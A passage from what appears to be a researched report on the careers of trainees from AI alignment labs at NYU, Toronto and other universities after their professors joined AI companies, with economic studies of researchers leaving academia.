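Roeder's place at Princeton counts as a university position, although he has probably left. Feng counts as an alignment researcher because of his 2024 study of AI judges.

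### Careers after NYU

None of the four traced NYU trainees now works at Anthropic, Bowman's employer. Michael came closest to following him into a frontier company. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Julian Michael* lists him as a research scientist who split his time mostly between alignment and the formal study of meaning in language. He then ran the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, and now works on safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta.

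Pfau started his PhD in the autumn of 2022, when Bowman was already on leave, but he describes his place at NYU as "Bowman Lab" in his CV. From December 2023 he also did contract work for Anthropic, where one of his supervisors was employed. He contributed to a report on what philosophers' work implies about whether language models could deserve moral consideration. Whether Bowman arranged the contract is unknown. Bae and Anil also worked for a supervisor's employer at about the same time.

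Pfau took a full research post at the UK AI Security Institute before finishing his degree, and MATS still listed him as an NYU student at the end of 2025. In 2026 he left the institute to help found Resolution, a non-profit that combines mathematical theory with experiments on alignment. He has continued to work on scalable oversight through both moves. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate, a scalable oversight method.

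Resolution also plans to operate on a scale few university labs could match, with 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Its founders considered joining an existing AI company, which would have given them easier access to advanced models, but chose to remain independent. They wanted to be free to speak out if their research turned up mainly obstacles, and they thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches.

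Before joining NYU, Stickland earned a PhD at the University of Edinburgh and was mentored by Owain Evans in the MATS programme. According to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, he now works at the UK institute on "AI control red teaming", which means attacking the safeguards meant to contain an untrustworthy AI system to see whether they hold. He also studies models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. This work follows from his backdoor experiments at NYU, so his time there seems to have prepared him directly for the government post.

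Other people are harder to trace. Rein was in the group in February 2023, when he and Bowman spoke at an event listed in Princeton University's *AI Safety*. Rein spoke about scalable oversight, and later that year he led the work on GPQA. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Nikita Nangia* confirms that Bowman advised Nangia's PhD, but does not give a graduation date or a later job.

The group began with about a dozen researchers, and some of the people in the table joined later. The table therefore lists only some of the group's members, and a complete list could look quite different.

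### An NYU postdoc who became a professor

Feng's career is the best example of alignment research moving from NYU to another university. Bowman and He He jointly supervised him as a postdoc until 2024. That April he was the last author of the study of AI judges' bias towards their own writing, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher on a project. Bowman was listed in the middle, and the first author, Panickssery, had worked on the study through MATS. Feng seems to have been supervising other people's alignment research before he had his own lab.

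George Washington University then hired Feng as an assistant professor, which allows him to admit his own doctoral students. His move took a researcher from NYU but gave universities as a whole another supervisor. If he took one student a year, as Duvenaud usually does, in four years he would open as many places as the highest estimate of those lost in the first two years of Bowman's recruiting halt. It is unconfirmed how many students he has taken, or how many of them work on alignment.

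Bowman deserves only part of the credit, because Feng was also He He's postdoc. Two of her other postdocs became professors at about the same time, Abulhair Saparov at Purdue University and Chen Zhao at NYU Shanghai. Cho co-supervised Zhao, and Bowman has no known role in training Saparov or Zhao.

### Would the trainees have joined companies anyway?

Unlike the leaders who joined companies, He He stayed at her university. Her three students who completed PhDs in 2024 all went to frontier companies: Yanda Chen to Anthropic, Pang to Meta and Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind. Her three former postdocs, including Feng, all went to universities.

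This suggests that a trainee's career stage mattered more than the supervisor's employer. People who take a postdoc have often already decided to try for a professorship, while a new PhD graduate in machine learning can choose between a postdoc and a much better-paid company job. The two Toronto PhD graduates whose jobs are known, Anil and Lorraine, also went to companies. The numbers are small, and some of the students had several advisers, but this pattern makes it hard to argue that Bowman's example drew away students who would otherwise have stayed in academia.

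He He's master's graduates had more varied careers. One began a PhD at NYU, and the others took jobs at Google, HBO Max and a start-up called Verneek. For students like these, a university lab may have been a route into the technology industry, with no connection to alignment.

### Careers after Toronto

Anil spent roughly a decade at the University of Toronto before he joined Anthropic permanently. He began his bachelor's degree there in 2014, finished first in his engineering science class in 2019, and started a PhD the same year (Anil, 2023). Before he worked with Grosse at Anthropic, he worked with a Google Research team in 2021 and 2022 on whether language models can handle problems longer than those they were trained on. According to his University of Toronto page, he is now on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as is Grosse.

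Of the trainees traced, only Anil now works at the same company as his former supervisor. Bae may also have joined Anthropic after his PhD, since he also worked there as a student, but his job after the degree is unconfirmed. Working there with Grosse may have made Anthropic a more obvious next employer for both of them, though one confirmed case is too few to estimate the strength of that effect.

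Grosse's other former students are mostly missing from the table. The Vector Institute lists papers he wrote with Yuhuai Wu, Guodong Zhang and James Lucas, among others, but co-authorship alone does not establish that he supervised them. Mengye Ren, now at NYU, co-wrote two of the listed papers, from 2017 and 2018. Toronto's machine learning community has thus helped keep NYU's group going as well as supplying staff to companies.

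Duvenaud's earlier trainees studied subjects other than alignment. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of academic advisers, lists two of his PhD graduates, Cremer in 2020 and Grathwohl in 2021, but omits Lorraine, who also finished a PhD with him. Lorraine works on nested optimisation, in which one learning problem contains another, and is now at an NVIDIA research lab. Roeder completed a master's degree with Duvenaud in 2018 and went to Princeton for a PhD with Ryan Adams, who had supervised Duvenaud's postdoc at Harvard.

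Dami Choi may also belong here, but it is unclear who supervised her. She and Duvenaud published together in 2018, 2023 and 2024, a period that covers both his change of subject and most of his time at Anthropic. Their 2018 paper was about a technique for training probabilistic models, and she was the first author of their 2023 study on verifying a model's training data. At least one of his established collaborators could therefore move into safety research with him, so he did not have to wait for new students.

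### Before and after the professors moved

The five traced trainees who left a lab after its professor began working with Anthropic (Michael, Pfau, Stickland, Feng and Anil) all work in alignment. Roeder left long before Duvenaud's move and went into general machine learning. Lorraine's departure date is uncertain, although his last joint paper with Duvenaud appeared in 2023. Of the untraced trainees, Cremer and Grathwohl also left before the move.

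The timing of the professors' own research explains their trainees' move towards alignment better than the professors' company jobs do. The University of Toronto's *David Duvenaud wins CS-Can/Info-Can Outstanding Early Career Computer Science Researcher Award* dates Duvenaud's turn to AI safety to 2022, the year before he took a position at Anthropic that it describes as full-time. Students who had graduated by 2021 had no alignment project to join in his lab. Bowman's group, by contrast, recruited for alignment from its first day, so most of its members had chosen the field before they arrived. Pfau, for instance, had co-written a paper on how AI systems can learn the wrong goal before he came to NYU.

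Two of Duvenaud's known PhD graduates had left two or three years before he did, which is further evidence that his departure didn't break up an active group of doctoral students. His absence might have delayed their replacements.

### Who supervises students now

Both Toronto professors are again possible supervisors. Grosse kept admitting graduate students while working at Anthropic, and he also takes undergraduates. According to his University of Toronto page, several of these undergraduates have published as first authors at leading machine learning conferences, but he doesn't have time for all the qualified students who apply. Duvenaud again links to instructions for joining his group.

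Duvenaud may have gained at least one junior colleague since his return. Raymond Douglas did not list Toronto as an affiliation on *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, but he did a year later on the study of conversations with Claude. He and Duvenaud also wrote a 2026 paper on how AI systems think of their own identity. Douglas may be a student or hold some other position, so he isn't in the table.

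At NYU, He He and Ren are the group's two leaders on campus, and Izmailov, elsewhere in the university, is another possible supervisor. A colleague can take over supervision when a professor is away, as He He apparently did with Pfau. This works for students already admitted, but it is much less certain that it makes up for the students an absent professor would have chosen.

### The students Bowman never admitted

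Bowman announced on his NYU page that he would stop recruiting students and staff for two years. But at the group's launch, he had expected it to add a "couple of PhD students," who would normally have started in autumn 2023, when the halt began.

The calculation below can only illustrate how many PhD places this removed. It assumes that the group would have admitted two students a year for two years, and that Bowman would have supervised either all of them or, because he had a second principal investigator, half. It also assumes that colleagues then open either no extra places or one a year. All of these rates are assumptions, except the one Bowman described as a "couple".

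| Illustrative scenario | Places Bowman did not fill | Extra places filled by colleagues | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 2 × 2 years = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 × 2 years = 4 | 1 × 2 years = 2 | 2 |
| No loss | 1 × 2 years = 2 | 1 × 2 years = 2 | 0 |

Only extra students count as an offset. If He He would have admitted the same number of students whether or not Bowman was on leave, her students do not replace his. A department might also give an unused place to a professor in a different field. NYU would then train as many people as before, but fewer of them in alignment.

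The loss may have continued after 2025, because Bowman closed admissions for as long as he was on leave, and he is still away. If he also admitted nobody in 2025 and 2026, the first column would double, giving a range of four to eight places before any offset. At five years per PhD, even four places would be 20 years of students' research.

These missing students could help explain why the count of NYU alignment papers falls to zero in 2025 and 2026. Students who started in 2023 and 2024 would have been in their third and second years during 2025–26, when doctoral students often publish regularly. Without them, the group depended on its existing members, several of whom were leaving. The number of new PhD graduates would fall later, since a student who started in 2023 might not finish until 2028.

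Closing the lab to staff may have mattered just as much. Of the four traced NYU trainees, only Pfau came as a PhD student. The other three were postdocs or research staff, who can start a project without years of coursework and often leave after a year or two. Leaving one such post empty for several years could therefore mean several fewer people trained in the group. Bowman's plans for these jobs were too vague to support an estimate of how many.

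There were probably enough good applicants. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* and says that "Academia is not hurting for students." The topic's popularity helps the remaining professors fill their places but doesn't increase the number of professors, so an applicant who went to another supervisor instead of Bowman may have taken a place from someone else.

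### Mentoring through MATS

Bowman, Grosse and Duvenaud all mentor for MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced ones for a short project. The program lets professors who work at companies keep training people without a university having to admit them. MATS lists Bowman's subjects as AI control, red-teaming, deception and models built to misbehave, and Duvenaud's as forecasting, strategy and the social effects of AI.

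Grosse's part of the programme is the best documented. According to MATS, he meets fellows individually for one to two hours a week. They work on improving influence functions and related methods, or use them to study questions such as why training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave more widely. He brings projects that are ready to start and lets the strongest fellows follow their own ideas. A student in his Toronto lab might do similar work.

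But a fellowship is much shorter than a PhD. Suppose a fellow gets 12 to 24 hours of individual supervision over 12 weeks, while a doctoral student meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 40 weeks a year, for five years, or 200 hours in total. On these assumptions, a professor would have to mentor about eight to 17 fellows to provide as much individual time as one PhD student receives, and replacing four doctoral places would take about 33 to 67 fellowships.

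Counting hours may understate what MATS achieves, because some fellows arrive with most of the training they need. Grosse looks for people who already know how language models work internally, have a strong background in statistics or applied mathematics, and can work independently for weeks. For them, a few months with the right mentor might be enough to enter the field, as the self-preference study suggests. A university is better for someone who still needs to learn those skills, as it was for Anil, who could progress there from first-year undergraduate to alignment researcher.

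Former NYU trainees have also become mentors. Pfau and Stickland have both mentored for MATS, and Stickland also for two similar programmes, SPAR and Pivotal. In 2023, early in his PhD, Pfau guided four newcomers to the field at AI Safety Camp. They built a test of whether language models give consistent answers to an arithmetic task. Training at NYU therefore reached people who never enrolled there, although nobody can say how many of them would have found other mentors.

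These programmes do not remove the need for longer training, because many employers want people who already have it. Resolution does not currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that it could unintentionally reduce opportunities for them. Its recruitment of experienced researchers may also leave fewer people to mentor beginners elsewhere. The founders have asked for ideas on creating postdoc-like posts for younger researchers with their own research plans, similar to the jobs Feng and Stickland once held in Bowman's group.

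## Other safety-focused labs whose leaders took company posts

Bowman, Grosse and Duvenaud all worked part-time or full-time for the same company, so their labs alone aren't enough to tell whether the results at NYU and Toronto were typical. For comparison, this section covers professors who led a university lab working on AI safety, robustness or trustworthy AI before taking a substantial post at a frontier company. A robust system keeps working when its inputs change, including when somebody changes them on purpose. Trustworthy AI is a looser label that also covers subjects such as fairness and privacy.

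Four professors clearly meet this rule. Anca Dragan went from Berkeley to Google DeepMind, and Aleksander Mądry went from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to OpenAI. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in the summer of 2026. Many other moves don't meet the rule. For example, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California took academic leave to join Google DeepMind in March 2026, but 张 describes his earlier research as reinforcement learning (training by reward) for small open models, not safety.

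### Anca Dragan, from Berkeley to Google DeepMind

Dragan founded Berkeley's InterACT Lab, which designs algorithms for robots and other AI systems that work with people. In her biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, she says alignment has been one of the lab's core problems since it began. Part of this research involves inferring people's preferences from their actions. A robot that watches someone carry a full cup slowly might infer that they care more about avoiding spills than about speed. But people make mistakes, and a robot that treated every action as deliberate would learn those mistakes as preferences.

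Dragan listed this problem among her safety interests in *Anca Dragan*, a Future of Life Institute profile written while she was at Berkeley. She doubted that current progress would lead to general AI soon, but she worried that even narrow systems could have catastrophic side effects for society and that designers lacked good ways to anticipate them.

Anca Dragan is now on leave to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *Anca Dragan*, a profile on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives her titles at both the company and Berkeley, and neither biography mentions a return date. Her company post covers far more than one lab's subject. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the company's safety teams work on oversight, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, among other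 things. The review lists both Dragan and Zac Kenton, who is first author on the company's 2026 study of debate training.

It is less clear who supervises her Berkeley students. On Underline she writes "I run the InterACT Lab", so she has apparently not handed it over. She may meet the students regularly, or a colleague may do most of the supervision.

The lab probably still publishes. Anca D. Dragan's entry on a bibliography site for computer scientists lists at least six papers from 2025. One of them, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is Google DeepMind's public research agenda and shouldn't count as Berkeley's. Two papers from October 2025 are much closer to the lab's subjects. One is about controlling recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, with instructions in ordinary language, and the other is about training AI agents to empower the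 people they work with. At least some of the research for these two was probably done at Berkeley, although their subject matter is weak evidence of that.

### Aleksander Mądry, from MIT to OpenAI

Mądry's group was known for its research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. An attacker might change an image of a panda so little that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier calls it something else. In 2018 Mądry and four co-authors proposed training models against the worst such change. For an input *x* with the correct label *y*, the training looks for parameters *θ* that solve

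min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner part searches, as an attacker would, for the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the model to lower that worst-case loss. Ordinary training has only the outer part, with *δ* fixed at zero. The method takes more computation because the search runs repeatedly during training, but a university lab had enough computing power to use it on image classifiers.

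In March 2023 Mądry was still based at MIT. *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), a biography filed for a US House hearing, describes him as director of the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-leader of the university's AI Policy Forum. He then took leave to join OpenAI, where he set up the Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause severe harm. In 2024 the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning, a reassignment reported in The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

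Mądry has since left OpenAI. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which relays a report in The Verge, says he planned a new venture on the economic effects of AI. His MIT homepage, *Aleksander Mądry*, still lists him as on leave at OpenAI, and it is unconfirmed whether he has resumed his duties at MIT.

Some of Mądry's students finished their degrees while he was on leave at OpenAI. *From Data, to Models, and Back* (Ilyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis on making machine learning more predictable, lists two advisers, Mądry and his MIT colleague Constantinos Daskalakis. Khaddaj's thesis from the same year, *How Data Drives ML Models Performance*, lists only Mądry. Khaddaj's is the better evidence on whether a professor on leave can see students through to a degree. Ilyas was already publishing with Mądry by 2019, so most of his training came before the leave, and he had a second adviser on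 campus. Khaddaj had no second adviser on record and does not appear on Mądry's list of papers, which ends in 2021, so Mądry probably did more of that supervision from OpenAI.

Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Mądry also wrote a paper which found that training data influences models of different sizes in consistent ways. This is useful to universities because a lab could then learn something about the data behind a large model from experiments on small ones. Arb Research classes the paper as an OpenAI output, but crediting OpenAI alone would hide MIT's part in the work. Khaddaj was a doctoral student there, and so was Engstrom (*Logan Engstrom*, MIT Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, last updated October 2024).

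MIT CSAIL's page *Aspen Hopkins*, updated in January 2026, still lists a PhD student in both the Madry Lab and the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. But existing students can keep a lab going for years after it stops taking new ones. Mądry invites applicants to mention his name, but that invitation may be as old as the line about OpenAI.

Teaching stopped more abruptly. Mądry lists at least one course in every calendar year from 2012 to 2023, and none after the algorithms course he taught in spring 2023. Some students at other universities told The Atlantic that courses had suddenly disappeared because the professor was on leave at an AI company, according to 爱范儿. Losing a teacher affects far more people than a pause in admissions does, although a department can usually find someone else to teach algorithms.

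### Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, from Stanford and Illinois to Meta

Koyejo and Li went to Meta together from Virtue AI, a company they had founded with Dawn Song. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (25 June 2026) reported that Meta was hiring all three and other members of the team. Virtue AI sold security tools to businesses, including software that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and software that blocks unsafe behaviour while those systems run. Meta took on the team without buying the whole company, and the terms are undisclosed.

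Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR, while Li and Song report to the executive Nat Friedman. A post in a research lab may leave Koyejo more room to publish with his students, but this is only a guess from the organisation chart, and Meta's internal announcement was mostly about keeping its products and agents safe.

The evidence for the moves comes from journalists. Axios saw the internal announcement, and 张, citing The Information, says both professors started in July. Neither university appears to have announced the terms. In July it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave.

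The answer matters because Koyejo's group is large. The Stanford Trustworthy AI Research website lists him as the only principal investigator, with six postdocs, 16 PhD students, and about 15 master's students, undergraduates, visitors and doctoral students trying out the lab. If he kept one eight-hour day a week for Stanford and spent all of it in individual meetings, each postdoc and PhD student would get about 22 minutes. The postdocs could help the students day to day, and some students may have a second adviser, but Stanford would still need a professor to take responsibility for the students' degrees.

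A long pause in admissions would also eliminate more student places than at Toronto. Sixteen students in a five-year degree implies about three new ones a year, compared with Duvenaud's one, so a two-year pause would mean about six fewer students. The research at stake includes open models. One of Koyejo's doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded model that anyone can download.

Li's lab is harder to assess. The University of Illinois' directory entry *Bo Li*, which predates her move, lists her as an associate professor in computing and in electrical engineering, with posts at two research centres. Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* shows that she was part of its Science of Trustworthy AI programme while an Illinois professor, so her lab was doing safety research with outside support. It is unconfirmed whether she is on leave and, if so, on what terms. The arrangements for her students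 and the future of the Schmidt funding are also unconfirmed.

Both professors were already dividing their time between their labs and the start-up before Meta hired them, so any fall in their labs' output could have begun then. Comparing the years before and after July 2026 would miss an earlier decline.

### Scott Aaronson, Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell

Three other professors do not meet the rule but make useful contrasts. Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. His work there included designing a hidden statistical watermark that would let the company recognise text its models had written. He planned to stay for one year but stayed for two, returning to Texas in 2024. His university group worked on quantum computing, so the university did not lose an alignment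 lab when he left, and if anything it gained a professor with experience of safety work at an AI company.

Jacob Steinhardt already led an alignment lab at Berkeley, the only university group on Bowman's 2022 list of places to look for a job. He left for Transluce, a non-profit he co-founded in 2024 that builds publicly available tools for examining AI systems. A non-profit can take as much of a founder's time as a company does, so his students may lose just as much supervision. The public may lose less, because Transluce has no commercial models to protect and can publish more freely.

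Steinhardt continued his academic work. Arb Research lists two of his 2025 papers. In one, he, Yaowen Ye and Cassidy Laidlaw studied what to do when the people supervising a model are unreliable. They found that correcting the example answers the model learns from works better than training it on people's preferences between answers. In the other, he and Kayo Yin studied which internal components let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Arb Research gives no affiliations, so the papers are better evidence that he kept publishing than that his Berkeley lab was running normally. His terms with the university are also unconfirmed.

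Hadfield-Menell stayed at MIT. His Algorithmic Alignment Group studies how AI systems learn people's values, how incentives shape their behaviour, and what policy should do about them. It has one leader and sits inside a larger group at CSAIL, so its structure makes it no better able to withstand losing its leader than Mądry's lab in the same building, but it has not had to manage without its professor. Arb Research names Stephen Casper, who has been a doctoral student in the group, among the researchers on unlearning, which attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

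### Which arrangements go with a lab that keeps working

The table compares the seven cases. "Own lab" means one professor leads the group, even if it belongs to a larger department or centre.

| Professor | Leaders and structure | Absence | Return date | Signs of continuing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan | Own lab, with ties to a centre with ten faculty members | On leave | None given | Papers in 2025, probably some from Berkeley |
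| Mądry | Own lab, within a centre he directed | On leave from 2023, present status unconfirmed | None given | Two theses in 2025, a student listed in 2026 |
| Koyejo | Own lab | Unconfirmed | None given | Too early to judge |
| Li | Own lab | Unconfirmed | None given | Too early to judge |
| Aaronson | Quantum computing group | On leave, 2022–24 | One year, later extended | Returned, but had no alignment lab before |
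| Steinhardt | Own lab | Unconfirmed | None given | Papers in 2025, affiliations unclear |
| Hadfield-Menell | Own lab, within a larger group | None | – | Group active under the same leader |

A centre with several professors ought to be best able to carry on after losing one, since a colleague can take over supervision. The Berkeley centre in Dragan's row is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the model for the one Bowman wanted at NYU. The Berkeley centre's *Our People* lists ten faculty members from several universities, along with research scientists, seven research fellows, an executive director and an assistant director. Dragan is still among the ten, with no mention of her leave.

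But its long list of professors can overstate how many of them could step in for a departing colleague. Some are at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton, and two of those at Berkeley work mainly on health or inequality. Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, mentors or works with five of the seven research fellows. If he, rather than Dragan, had joined a company, most of the fellows would have needed a new mentor, much as they would in a lab with a single leader. Parts of the page are years old, so the current numbers may differ.

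A formal centre seems to matter less than the people and money behind it. Mądry's centre still had a student in 2026, but a centre does not by itself provide a thesis supervisor. Berkeley's centre has staff for administration and fundraising, one of whom is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that also received the grant for Bowman's dataset project. This kind of support lets researchers continue while a professor is away, if someone else can direct the research.

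Professors seem more likely to keep admitting students if they join a company part-time than if they take full leave. Grosse continued to take graduate students while working at Anthropic, whereas Bowman stopped. Dragan may be an exception, since she says she runs her lab while on leave, but it is unconfirmed whether she has admitted anyone. The difference is smaller for students already in a lab, for whom a professor's responsiveness may matter more than being on campus. Mądry saw at least two students through to their degrees while he was at OpenAI.

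Most of the professors who returned had expected to. Aaronson stayed past his original year but went back, while Bowman, whose end date kept changing, is still away. These cases don't show that universities could bring people back by insisting on a date, because professors who intend to return are more willing to agree to one, and a university can do little if someone decides to resign instead. At least one Berkeley professor, Pieter Abbeel, another member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and kept his professorship.

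Of the four features, a second professor on campus who works on the same problems therefore seems most likely to keep a lab alive, and NYU's experience with He He and Mengye Ren fits this. The conclusion rests partly on how supervision works, because seven cases are too few to separate the effects of the features. The cases are also well known, which biases the comparison toward labs that survive. Famous professors attract strong students, co-advisers and donors, who help a lab survive, while a smaller lab that closed when its leader left might have taken down its website and been overlooked. Old web pages can also make labs look more active than they are, because they still list students and leaders who may have left.

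The first useful evidence about Stanford and Illinois will come from the students who start in autumn 2027, because universities had already chosen the 2026 entrants when Meta's hiring became public. Papers will become useful evidence later, because Koyejo's 16 doctoral students could keep his lab publishing until about 2030 even if he admits no more.

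## Statistical studies of scientists who leave

About 70% of the AI researchers who leave US universities for other employers are still outside academia five years later. This figure comes from a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Ufuk Akcigit and three other economists. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* follows about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Studies of this size can measure the typical effects of moving, such as how much less a researcher publishes, which can't be estimated from seven professors' careers. But none of the studies below separates alignment from other research, and there seems to be no statistical study of alignment labs alone.

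### Who leaves, and for what pay

Akcigit's team linked published papers to US payroll records by matching authors' names, places and employers, which worked for 63% of the author-paper pairs. They counted anyone who had published more papers in AI and closely related subjects than in any other field as an AI researcher. They classed everyone whose best-paid job was outside a university as working in "industry", which would include a researcher at an alignment non-profit.

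By that definition, the share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. About 2.2% of those at universities left each year around 2010, and about 3.4% did by the early 2020s. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of older ones. The academics in the data include PhD students and postdocs who have written at least one paper, so many of the younger leavers were probably taking a first job after their training. The rate for older researchers is a better guide to how often established professors leave.

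The pay gap between industry and universities is widest among the best-paid researchers. In 2021, a researcher at the threshold of the best-paid 1% earned about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 at a university, in 2015 dollars. The figures for 2001 were $595,000 and $301,000, so the gap grew from about $294,000 to more than $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the payroll records leave out stock options that employees have not yet exercised. Most people who move gain far less. Three years after leaving academia, the average AI researcher's pay was 63% higher than expected from the pay of researchers who had moved between universities.

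Some academics take company money without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities averaged 9.9% from 2001 to 2016 and 11.5% from 2017 to 2021. The true figures must be higher, since the records miss most consulting. A professor in Bowman's position, on leave and paid mainly by a company, would count as having left. Whether a professor in Grosse's position counted as an academic would depend on which employer paid more. The data end before any of the three professors joined Anthropic.

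Professors are a small part of these flows. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) used LinkedIn profiles to find 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded companies between 2004 and 2018. Seventy of them kept a university affiliation, so arrangements like Grosse's were already common. One professor left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018. Those who left were also increasingly influential, accounting for about 5% of AI professors' citations at the affected universities between 2005 and 2011 and almost 19% in 2018. Departures then fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019, according to updated data from the same researchers in the AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI.

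### Comparing changes in two groups

To find out what a departure causes, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A common method, difference-in-differences, bases that estimate on a similar group that had no departure. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a colleague | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| Lost nobody | 20 | 22 | +10% |

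The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the change in the group that lost nobody. Its output rose by 10%, perhaps because grants grew or journals accepted more papers.
2. Apply that change to the other group. Without the loss, it would have gone from 10 papers to 11.
3. Compare this with what happened. The group published 9 papers, which is 18% fewer than 11.

The effect is (9/10) ÷ (22/20) − 1 ≈ −18%. The first group's own fall of 10% understates the effect because it ignores the growth that the group missed. Comparing only the later years, 9 papers against 22, would attribute to the loss a gap that mostly existed beforehand.

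The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the departure. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. If they weren't, the estimate is suspect.

### What researchers publish after moving

Akcigit's team used this method to study people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. The team compared them with researchers who had moved from one university to another, since both groups had been willing to change jobs. Before moving, those who went to industry published less than the comparison group, 2.1 papers a year compared with 3.4, but the trends in the two groups were similar. The team left out the final year before each move, when people may work less because they are looking for a job.

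Three years after moving to industry, the researchers published about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year, previously 65%, fell by 30 percentage points relative to that group. Their patents rose more than sixfold, from only 0.06 a year to roughly one every two and a half years.

Moving to a company would not necessarily cut a given professor's papers by 65%. Some people move because they are tired of writing papers and want to build products, and they might have published less wherever they worked. Comparing them with people who changed universities does not remove that difference. The study also included only people who stayed out of academia for at least four years, so Duvenaud, who spent sixteen months at Anthropic, would not have qualified.

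Publication may fall less among alignment researchers. Akcigit and his co-authors interpret their results as a shift from open science to proprietary research, and suggest that commercial incentives may lead companies to neglect long-term work on alignment and safety. But Anthropic employed Bowman, Grosse and Duvenaud to work on safety, and all three co-authored public papers while they were there. Duvenaud's output had fallen before he joined, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed.

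Because people who move differ from people who stay, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Conference decisions are partly luck, so this is fairly good evidence that companies respond to a visible success, and that some researchers who left would not have gone without it. People who moved to top companies then published less. The paper estimates the total loss at about 1,000 public AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

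In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and his co-authors found that AI researchers in industry published less than academics but received twice as many citations on average. Companies may make researchers more influential by giving them better computers and more data, or they may just hire people whose work is already widely cited. Jurowetzki's team asked whether things would be different if those who moved had stayed, and suggested comparing the content of each person's papers before and after the move with that of peers who remained in academia. According to Akcigit and his co-authors, Jurowetzki and other colleagues later found that academics who went to industry produced less novel work.

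These results all concern the person who moved and provide little evidence about the students and colleagues left at the university. Those people are harder to study because a professor's reasons for leaving may affect them too. A department in decline, for example, might lose its best professor and its best students in the same year.

### Colleagues of scientists who died

Natural experiments avoid that problem because an event outside anyone's control removes the scientist. *Superstar extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) uses sudden deaths. Among 10,349 leading US life scientists, it identifies 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research.

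The three economists then traced 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors, all of them on the faculty of US medical schools. They matched 96% of them with co-authors of leading scientists who had not died. The two people in each pair were at similar career stages, had published at similar rates up to the death and had worked with their famous colleague to a similar extent. The economists counted the papers each person published each year, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

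After a scientist died, co-authors' weighted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The decline became statistically significant only after three or four years, perhaps because the co-authors were still using the scientist's last ideas or grants they already had. Output fell even when the researchers excluded papers written with the dead scientist, so the loss of that scientist's share of the work does not fully explain the decline.

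A loss of ideas fits the results best. Co-authors who worked on the same topics as the dead scientist suffered most. Co-authors did no worse than others if the scientist had sat on grant panels or knew people who had, which is evidence against the theory that stars mainly help their friends get money. Only about 12% of the co-authors worked at the dead scientist's institution, and on average the co-authors had last published with the scientist nine years before the death. The study therefore covers a wide network of established researchers, many with their own labs. It deliberately leaves out current students and postdocs, who are the main concern when a professor leaves an alignment lab.

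Established professors may depend more on their co-authors than on their department colleagues. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* studied scientists in Germany whose colleagues the Nazi government had dismissed. It found that the quality of the local department had no effect on professors' output, but that losing good co-authors reduced it. An NYU professor who never wrote papers with Bowman might therefore lose little when Bowman goes to San Francisco, and one who often wrote with him could keep doing so by video call.

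### Newcomers after a death

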